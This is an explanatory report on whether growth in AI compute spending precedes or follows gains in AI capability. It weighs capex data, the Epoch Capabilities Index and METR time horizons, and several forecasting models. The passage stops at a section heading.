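# Which comes first, spending on computing power or progress in AI capability? The evidence forecasters use

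## What it means for spending or capability to come first

Since about 2020, companies have built artificial intelligence (AI) models with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and the models have become far more capable. Forecasters watch both trends, and many project them forward together. But when one trend might slow, they need to know how that would affect the other. If investors pull back and data-centre budgets for 2028 come in at half the planned level, a forecaster has to say whether models will stop improving, improve more slowly or improve at about the same rate. If new models disappoint, she has to say whether investors will stop funding more computing power. She can't tell from the two trends rising together, because they would look similar whether spending drives capability, capability attracts spending, or both.

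Spending and capability are both currently rising fast. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five of the largest technology companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from the previous best of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

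### Spending and compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment on AI models. Researchers count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Compute investment is the money firms commit to or spend on chips, data centres and rented computing power. Nobody publishes that sum, so analysts mostly use capital expenditure (capex), a company's reported spending on long-lived assets. At the largest cloud companies, the "hyperscalers", capex now goes mostly to chips and data centres.

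Capex is a reasonable but rough stand-in for spending on AI compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the same five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, the companies do not disclose what share of their capex goes to AI, and Epoch AI found that they define capex differently. Microsoft includes new finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and equipment it has not yet paid for, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments. The date at which spending appears to rise can therefore depend on the accounting method.

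Compute can also grow faster than spending, because chips get cheaper. A flat budget buys more compute each year as long as prices keep falling. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measured the stock of computing power in the United States over several decades and found that its growth came almost entirely from the falling price of an operation, while investment grew much more modestly. Their data cover the whole computing sector and do not reflect how fast AI budgets have grown since.

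A laboratory divides its computing power among training, experiments and serving customers. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. Experimental compute is what the laboratory uses to try out methods, apart from its final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending grew roughly 2.2 times between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but expected that leading laboratories might keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total. During that time, capability could keep improving at the same pace well after growth in spending had slowed.

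Capability can also rise through algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets the same compute yield a better model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a laboratory trains its new model with four times the operations of the last one, using methods that need half the compute for the same result, effective compute grows eightfold. The extra hardware directly accounts for only a factor of four, although the laboratory probably needed compute to discover the better methods too.

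### Capability

Most measures of capability start from benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems with a score. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which makes long trends hard to draw. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles a technique from educational testing, Item Response Theory. Epoch AI explains that the technique allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In simplified form, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and

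expected score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting all the results at once places old and new models on a common scale even where they have few tests in common. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores carry meaning. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is thus somewhat larger than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

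METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known alternative, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of them and ran each model about eight times per task. For each model they then fitted

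probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks lengthen. When t equals h the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The choice of success rate makes a large difference to the level: horizons at 80% came out four to six times shorter. It made almost none to the trend, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on either measure and has since quickened.

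Neither yardstick directly measures usefulness. METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically. In METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. According to a second-hand account of that update, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models had designed for them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Customers pay for work, so a rise in the index need not bring a matching rise in revenue.

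### From a decision to a result

Several stages separate a decision to spend from a better model, and outsiders see each of them through different data, or not at all.

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A firm or its backers decide to fund new capacity | Announcements, forecasts of capex |
| Order | The firm contracts for chips, buildings and power | Suppliers' order books, in part |
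| Delivery | Chips arrive and begin to run | Reported capex, estimates of chip stocks |
| Experiments | Researchers try out methods | Very little |
| Training | The laboratory trains the final model | Estimates of training compute |
| Release | Customers or the public get the model | Benchmark scores, ECI, time horizon |
| Revenue | Customers pay for it | Company accounts |
| Next commitment | The firm decides on the next round | New forecasts of capex |

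The lead time is the delay between the decision to invest and the release of a model that uses the new compute. Epoch AI estimates that it ranges from almost nothing for rented chips to four or five years when the industry needs a new chip factory.

Two analysts can both have their dates right and still disagree about whether spending or capability came first, because they compare different events. In a hypothetical example, a firm commits money in January 2024, its chips start running in January 2025, and it releases the model it trained on them in October 2025. The model sells well, so the firm commits to a bigger cluster in March 2026, and the new chips arrive in March 2027. An analyst who compares the first commitment with the release finds that spending led capability by 21 months. Another compares the release with the second delivery, when much of the capital expenditure appears in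 the accounts, and finds that capability led spending by 17 months. Real firms run several such cycles at once, so the annual totals mix them.

The start and end of the chain are also hard to date. Epoch AI measures the lead time for a chip factory from when investors can credibly signal that they will fund it to somewhere between the first chips and full production, and it concedes that this is vague. For capability, METR plots each model at the date of its public announcement, but the laboratory has already had the capability for a while by then.

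Delays between a decision to spend and the spending itself can change capex figures even when no one's plans have changed. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its expected capex for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes the cut to late "third party capacity deliveries". If this explanation is right, Microsoft wanted the capacity as much as before but had to wait for it, and anyone who read capex as a record of decisions would have wrongly concluded that the company was losing interest in AI.

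### Four claims behind one word

Even with the links settled, "spending came first" can mean four different things.

Saying that spending came first can mean that it began to rise earlier. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at the market researcher Synergy Research Group, told Channel Dive, a trade publication, that hyperscalers' capital spending and the capacity they add each quarter had "ballooned" since the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. By that account, capability came first, because a product impressed people and money followed. But OpenAI had needed a good deal of compute to train the model behind ChatGPT, and a chart that starts a few years earlier could well show spending rising first. A quantity that grows by a steady percentage has no natural starting point, so someone has to pick a threshold to count as the beginning.

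A claim about turning points is about when the pace of growth changes. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. These two measures track roughly the same thing but differ by six months, so a finding that spending turned one quarter before capability would be well within measurement error. Epoch AI also observes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Even a well-dated turn in capability could result largely from these changes in method and have little to do with any earlier turn in spending.

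Spending may also come first in a predictive sense, if past spending improves a forecast of capability beyond what past capability alone gives. Economists call this relation Granger causality, but despite the name, it does not establish that spending caused the progress. A laboratory might run small experiments, become convinced that a new training method works, order chips, and release a much better model a year later. The chip orders would predict the better model, but they would not reveal how much worse it would have been with half the chips, since the new method may account for most of the improvement.

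The last claim is that intervening to change one would change the other. For example, if someone outside the system cut the supply of compute by a third, and researchers adapted as best they could, how much less capable would models be two years later? A useful answer includes the size of the effect and how long it takes to appear, neither of which the other three claims provide. Spending could start earlier, change direction earlier and predict capability well even if an extra billion dollars bought hardly any capability. It is also possible for capability to depend heavily on compute without any lag showing up in the data.

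A forecaster who expects present conditions to continue may need only a relation between spending and capability that predicts well. But one who asks what would happen if computing budgets were halved needs to know whether spending causes capability gains, because her scenario changes spending directly.

### The two causal routes

Compute can raise capability in two ways: it allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which is how laboratories find better algorithms. Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to hurt through both, with fewer or smaller experiments making new methods harder to discover. Few people in the field doubt that this route exists. Its strength is much less certain. Douglas and Verstyuk describe the common view that compute is the dominant driver of AI progress and broadly accept it, but their model gives researchers a large part as well:

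output = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is computing power, L the number of researchers and A a term for productivity. They set α at 0.20 from the share of research organisations' spending that does not go on pay. With that value, doubling compute while the number of researchers stays fixed raises output by about 15%. The equation takes the direction of cause as given, with compute among the inputs and progress as the output, so a good fit to past data cannot show that influence runs only that way.

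In the other direction, better models help fund computing power, most directly through revenue. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* estimates, from data for the second quarter of 2025, that generative AI added $50 billion a quarter to hyperscalers' revenue. That figure is more than a year old and depends on a guess about how much older services would have grown anyway. However, PYMNTS Intelligence found that the five companies' latest quarterly spending exceeded the cash from their operations by $31.8 billion, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from that cash. The others drew on reserves or raised money.

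That gap gives investor confidence a large role. Epoch AI argues that investors facing uncertain returns will fund a thousandfold expansion only in steps, checking what the products from each generation of models earn before deciding whether to pay for the next. Confidence can also weaken while spending is still climbing. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capex within six months. Competition can raise spending, however, because a firm that fears losing customers to a rival's stronger model may spend more even before its own products have paid off.

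A shock spreads differently depending on where it starts, because the routes join the chain at different points. If lenders lend less, chips that firms have already paid for still arrive and laboratories still train models on them, so capability may not be affected until the missing hardware would have come into use. If models stop improving, the next commitments are at risk immediately, but reported capex could keep rising for a year or more under old contracts. Someone who saw only a chart of spending rising while capability stood still might wrongly conclude that the two were unrelated.

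## What forecasting models assume about the direction of cause

To estimate how a smaller compute budget would affect capability, forecasters usually use a formal model, a set of equations that takes some quantities as given and calculates the rest from them. Because the calculation can't change the given quantities, the modeler chooses the direction of cause before looking at any data. Most AI forecasting models start with compute, while some economic models start with a jump in productivity and derive spending from it. A few models let spending and progress affect each other, but the modeler still assumes both links.

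### Models that start from compute

Forecasters were starting from compute before the current boom. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a framework by Tom Davidson built around effective compute. His best guess was that developers would need 10,000 times as much of it to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks as to train AI that could do a fifth of them. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach back to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain as a rough guide to how much compute training would take, and further back to Hans Moravec in 1988. All of these forecasters assumed that compute produces capability and tried to work out how much was needed.

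Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reduce the assumption to two equations. In the first, time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the quality of algorithms:

Y = F(A × C).

F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation, which they borrow from the economics of research, describes how algorithms improve over time:

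dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is experimental compute, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithms settles down once the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, this means

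g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

From the first equation, the growth of the time horizon is

g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A),

where ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues then suppose that laboratories split their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both parts then grow at the rate of the total, g_R, and

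g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.

The last step relies on historical data from 2019 to 2025, when METR's time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed the compute figures from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. If both growth rates were constant, ε must have been constant too, and time-horizon growth is a fixed multiple of compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

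The paper calls this relation causal, but that claim rests entirely on the first two equations. The two trends determine only the ratio between the growth rates, so the same data would fit equally well with g_R = k × g_Y, where capable models raise the money for compute. A check on two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, supports a constant ε, though the paper notes that the check can't distinguish its model from others with the same property. The equations also leave out any delay between obtaining compute and releasing a model, so they can't help determine which series moved first.

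The strongest assumption is that experimental compute is the only input in the second equation, so neither hiring more researchers nor using AI systems as researchers would make algorithms improve faster. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues accept that the assumption is contestable and say the model holds only while compute is the bottleneck.

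A version of the model in an appendix adds human researchers and gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute, not because researchers hardly matter. If AI agents came to count as researchers, the supply of labour could grow much faster, and a forecast based on compute alone would underestimate progress.

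The fixed split between training and experiments also rules out the shift towards training that Epoch AI expects. In another check, training is put at about a tenth of R&D compute, and at that split such a shift would lengthen the time horizon for a while even if the budget stayed flat.

Whitfill and colleagues base their projections on OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assume that spending growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate and that the number of operations a dollar buys keeps rising at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more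 because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow years. If returns to compute diminish as training runs get bigger, the delays grow. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability, for example, arrives seven years late instead of two.

These dates, which Whitfill and colleagues call mainly illustrative, are no longer current. METR's trend quickened in late 2024, as the previous section noted. Unless compute growth quickened in the same proportion, ε was not constant, and something other than the amount of compute helped speed up progress. The fit was also loose. Working backwards from their equations, Whitfill and colleagues estimate the rate of algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

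### What a sudden tenfold cut would do

The AI Futures Model predicts when AI will fully automate coding and then the rest of AI research. In this model, both labour and compute drive progress. Its predecessor, the model behind the scenario *AI 2027*, counted only labour as an input to better software. Before any new evidence came in, adding experimental compute delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year, and assuming slower growth in compute and staff delayed it by about another year.

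The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes projected series for compute and staff as inputs, so a disappointing AI system in the simulation doesn't shrink the next year's budget. It describes only some of its parameters as based on data and the rest as "intuitive guesses".

A 2026 calculation with a modified version of the model estimates how much progress would slow if an AI company suddenly lost 90% of its R&D compute. In the median case, progress is about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut falls equally on experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The slowdown is measured against a company whose compute and staff stop growing at the moment of the cut, so it would be larger compared with a company that kept expanding.

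The answer depends on whether compute counts as a stock or a flow. The stock is all the training compute a company has used so far, and the flow is what it uses each year. Many earlier models multiply the whole stock by the quality of today's algorithms. Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute and planned to use another 100 this year, but a cut reduces this year's compute to 10. If the modeller cuts the stock tenfold, the company in effect loses its best model, which overstates the damage. If the modeller leaves the stock alone and algorithms become twice as good, the formula gives (100 + 10) × 2 = 220 effective units. But the company used the better algorithms only on the 10 new units, so the true figure is closer to 100 + 10 × 2 = 120. The modified model uses this last calculation, applying each improvement only to compute used after its discovery.

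Under this accounting, progress falls tenfold on the day of the cut and then partly recovers, because better algorithms make each remaining operation worth more. The algorithms themselves also improve more slowly, since researchers can run fewer experiments. Once things settle, the slowdown N is

N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)),

where f is the factor by which research effort falls and β has the same role as in Whitfill's equation. A company with less hardware can reach a given level of capability only with better software, and the better its software already is, the harder it is to improve further. If improvements never got harder to find (β near zero), the slowdown would simply equal f. If they got harder very quickly, it would approach the full tenfold. With f at 2.5 and β at 1, progress slows fivefold.

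The value of f depends on how strongly research effort responds to experimental compute, an elasticity the developers estimated by polling AI researchers. They assume that, at present, ten times more experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5 times. As AI takes over more of the labour, compute becomes the main bottleneck and a cut slows progress more. If the cut comes two years before full automation of coding, the median slowdown is about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. The sixfold figure is therefore a reasonable summary of what the model's builders and the researchers they polled believe, but nobody has observed a laboratory losing nine-tenths of its compute.

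The timing of a halt in compute growth also makes a large difference. With one developer's parameters, full automation of coding comes in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, automation is delayed until 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the delay is only until March 2031, because by 2029 the company has already built up much more compute and used it to improve its software.

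### Models that start from better technology

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reverse the direction: productivity jumps first, and firms respond by investing. Output in their AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α,

where z is productivity, K is capital such as chips and data centres, and α, the weight of capital, is one-third. Firms add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. The amount of capital they want is then proportional to z, so if productivity rises 2.7 times, they want 2.7 times as much capital.

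The authors run this logic backwards, from spending to the jump that would justify it. Five large technology companies spent $155 billion on capital in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of it. For 2024 to 2027 the authors put total investment at $2,452 billion. In the model, that sum pays for replacing worn-out capital over four years and for one large expansion:

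productivity factor = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69.

About $1,050 billion goes on the expansion and $1,400 billion on replacement. A smaller jump in productivity would make the investment a loss.

This argument from revealed preference infers what managers believe from what they spend, so the 2.7 measures the productivity gain they appear to expect. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the gain may not be real. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were when they laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Firms may also be racing for a market that only one of them can win, in which case their combined spending would exceed what the market could justify. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as though each firm expected to be the sole survivor, and the implied factor still ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was,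 at the time of writing, forecast or estimated spending for 2026 and 2027.

Spending can't cause progress in this model, because jumps in productivity arrive at random, with a probability that doesn't depend on investment. If investors withdrew half their money, the AI sector would have less capital and produce less, but the next breakthrough would be just as likely. This is hard to reconcile with how laboratories work, since they need compute to find and train better models. However, the assumption makes it possible to infer beliefs from investment figures, which is the model's purpose.

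The model also shows why spending may rise first even when technology is the cause. It assumes a 50% chance in both 2028 and 2029 that another jump will follow the next year. That prospect alone raises the capital firms want in 2028 from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, before anyone knows whether the jump will come. In the data, investment would rise before productivity, though firms invested only because they expected productivity to rise.

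The model explains the timing of spending less well. The simple version predicts that the whole expansion happens in the first year, whereas actual spending has accelerated year after year. Adding the usual costs of rapid expansion doesn't help, because investment would then start high and slow down. Wachter and Wachter suggest that manufacturing delays and power supply affect the timing, but they leave the problem to later research.

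A 2025 essay published by Epoch AI makes a less formal argument for the same direction. It argues that better algorithms will probably raise spending on compute, at a time when many commentators expected the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficient models to reduce demand for chips. The essay gives two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same budget buys a more capable model (the performance effect). Cheaper and better AI services can also replace other things that firms pay for, especially labour, so customers buy much more of these services (the substitution effect).

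When AI gets cheaper relative to everything else, whether total spending on it rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to it. If σ is constant, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else is proportional to p^(1−σ), where p is the relative price of AI. With σ at 2, halving the price doubles the ratio. With σ at 0.5, halving the price cuts it by about 30%. Better algorithms act like a fall in price, so they raise AI's share of spending only if σ is above one.

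The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For decades, spending on computers rose as prices fell, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000. That share declined after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as few people want a second mobile phone. The AI market would avoid this saturation if AI could replace workers across the economy, because wages make up about 60% of US output and all computing hardware about 0.6%.

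The essay's main evidence is that algorithms improved quickly while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It can't show how much of the rise better algorithms caused, since spending might have grown as fast or faster without them. A forecaster who takes σ from the years before 2000 will also get the opposite sign from one who takes it from later years.

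### A model that runs both ways

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, joins the two directions in a loop. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, automation raises economic output, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes software progress with almost the same equation as Whitfill's:

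growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where S is software efficiency and I is spending on software research. The parameter φ, like β before, sets how much harder improvement becomes, and θ scales the whole. Money takes the place of experimental compute, so this version doesn't require compute to be the bottleneck in research.

Capability also affects spending, through an imaginary social planner who chooses each year's investment to maximize the population's total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Because the planner can look ahead, investment rises well before AI produces much of value. Here too, spending comes first partly because of the capability it is expected to bring.

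The planner invests far more than real investors have. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter track spent $381 billion that year, around one sixty-fifth as much. The planner invests so heavily because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value.

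Potlogea and Ho tried to make the result more realistic. They first assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, which barely changed investment in the first year. When they also gave investors a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. They write that it is "not entirely clear" why the gap with reality is so large. One explanation they consider is that the model is wrong in ways investors can see, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

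That last inference relies heavily on the model. A planner who cares about everyone's consumption for decades is a poor guide to how a lender decides whether to finance a data centre. The stepwise funding described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is much closer to how capability would affect actual budgets. GATE's optional treatment of uncertainty partly captures this, because the planner's beliefs change as results come in. Epoch AI itself warns that the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its broad patterns.

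Wachter and Wachter assume that firms are investing the right amount and infer from that amount how productive AI must be. GATE instead starts with an assumption about how productive AI will be and finds that firms invest far too little. Neither paper tests whether, or how strongly, firms' actual budgets respond to improvements in models.

A forecaster who asked these models about a funding cut, or about a run of disappointing models, would get answers that follow from their structure:

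| Model | If funders cut compute | If models stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth | Compute still follows OpenAI's forecasts |
| AI Futures Model | A tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold | The projected compute series stays the same |
| Wachter and Wachter | The AI sector produces less, but productivity is unaffected | Investment falls to replacement, about $440 billion a year by 2031 |
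| *GATE* | Less automation leaves less output to reinvest | With uncertainty switched on, the planner expects less and invests less |

The two problems are likely to occur together. Suppose new training methods stop producing gains in 2027, investors notice and cut budgets in 2028, and progress is very slow by 2029. Someone using a model in which compute alone drives progress would blame the whole slowdown on the budget cut and expect new funding to reverse it, even though part of the slowdown began before the cut and was unrelated to funding.

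## Dating the rise in spending and the rise in capability

To say which of two trends turned upwards first, a forecaster needs a date for each turn and some idea of how wrong that date could be. People who pick the date by eye tend to choose one near an event they already think important. A statistical fit makes the choice less arbitrary, though the result still depends heavily on which data series the forecaster uses.

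### Fitting one line, then two

Spending and compute grow by percentages, so the forecaster first puts them on a log scale. On that scale, a rise from $100 billion to $200 billion covers the same distance as a rise from $200 billion to $400 billion, and steady percentage growth makes a straight line. She fits one straight line to the whole series and then a line that bends once:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ).

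Here t is time and τ is the date of the bend. The last term is zero until τ, so the series grows at rate b before the bend and b + c after it. She tries thousands of values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error.

The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, so it always fits at least as well. To decide whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters, a forecaster uses a score that penalises them. Two common scores are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), and lower is better on both. Each extra parameter adds 2 points to the AIC and ln n points to the BIC, where n is the number of observations. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) uses the BIC in this way to choose between one rate of revenue growth and two.

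Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the ECI with the same method. The analysts didn't need to take the logarithm of the index, because its best score has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year for long stretches. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, they kept the 17 that set a new record and tried 5,000 possible dates for the acceleration. The date that fit best was 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Adding a bend to the trend line improved the fit by about 9 points, and the penalty for its two extra parameters was 4 points on the AIC and 5.7 on the BIC. The line with a bend therefore scored better than a straight line on both measures, but not by a wide margin.

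The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for when it did. To measure the uncertainty, the analysts repeatedly resampled their data and refitted the line. The bent line scored better than the straight one in about 90% of samples on the AIC and 80% on the BIC, but the middle 90% of dates for the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, a span of 17 months.

Even the end of that range comes before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, because the method could have produced the early date. It requires the two lines to meet at the bend. If scores jumped in September and then rose more steeply, the steeper line, extended backwards, would meet the old one some months before the jump. At the growth rates Epoch AI later estimated, 6 points a year for non-reasoning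 models and 14 for the record score since September 2024, a jump of about 3.4 points would put the bend in April. o1-mini scored about 4 points above the previous best model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data and compared how well they predicted later results. Three of four capability measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across these three, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves, which have no break date, did about as well on individual measures.

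The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. It is a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The three measures that did show acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training by reward works well. In other kinds of work, there may be no acceleration for a forecaster to put a date on.

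### How the time horizon's trend changed

Epoch AI dates the break in the time horizon to October 2024, but METR reports doubling times from several starting years. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update of its estimates, METR (2026) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates are equivalent to yearly growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold.

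These periods overlap, so the long average includes the fast recent years and understates how much growth has changed. The three figures also don't show when growth sped up, because later starting points would also give shorter doubling times if the acceleration had been gradual.

The update also shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. On the old set, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, about four doublings. On the enlarged set, it rose from 3.6 minutes to 214, almost six doublings. Since the time between the two releases was the same, the average doubling time fell from about 159 days to 109. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the human time for the rest.

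Growth may have changed again since then. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. A standard fit can't yet date such a change. Epoch AI, for example, doesn't test for a break in roughly the last tenth of the record dates, because a break there would be based on very few models.

### What the spending and compute series show

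Wachter and Wachter compiled the annual capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The combined total was $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. It fell 3% in 2023, then grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecast of about $755 billion for 2026 implies growth of 98%. That forecast is now slightly out of date. It included $180 billion for Alphabet, which now expects to spend $195–205 billion, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Capex in the latest quarter, which PYMNTS Intelligence reported as $230.4 billion, was 118% higher than a year earlier.

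The first four totals, plotted at the middle of each year on a log scale, are enough to date a bend in spending. The line through 2022 and 2023 slopes slightly down, the line through 2024 and 2025 rises by 69% a year, and they meet in September 2023, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT. A bent line has four free numbers, so it fits four totals perfectly and leaves no errors from which to judge how reliable the date is. Amazon's capex, which also pays for warehouses, accounts for the whole fall in 2023. Without Amazon, the bend moves to early November.

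Total capex can also grow at an increasing rate even if each part of it grows at a constant rate. Suppose firms spend a constant $145 billion a year on everything else, and AI spending starts at $5 billion and doubles every year. The total grows by 3% in the first year, then by 6%, 12%, 22% and 36%. A forecaster fitting two lines to the total would find a bend several years in, although AI spending had doubled every year from the start.

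Evidence on compute suggests that something like this happened. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth in the training compute of notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. It also found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers, a direct measure of money spent on AI, rose 1.9-fold a year from 2019. Fast growth started long before the ECI's first data point in December 2021 if measured by training compute, but only in late 2023 if measured by total capex.

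The computing capacity added by new AI chips also surged after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. That growth therefore slowed just as growth in capex and capability picked up. Synergy Research Group reports in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) that annual growth in cloud revenue had risen for 12 quarters in a row, which means customers' spending began to accelerate in late 2023.

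| Series | Growth | Apparent turn |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1-fold a year since 2010 | None dated |
| Capex of five firms | −3% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 69% in 2025 | Up, about September 2023 |
| New AI chip capacity | About 6-fold in 2023, 2.5-fold a year since | Down, about the start of 2024 |
| Best ECI score | 8.3 points a year, then 15.5 | Up, April 2024 (90% interval March 2023 to August 2024) |
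| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 89 days since 2024 | Up, October 2024 |

People can cite accurate figures for capital expenditure to argue that spending led capability. They can also use such figures to argue that capability attracted the money, because capital expenditure was flat until after ChatGPT impressed people.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capital spending grew 70% a year from March 2023, but a series that begins with GPT-4's release can't show whether the boom began earlier.

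### Did research compute speed up too?

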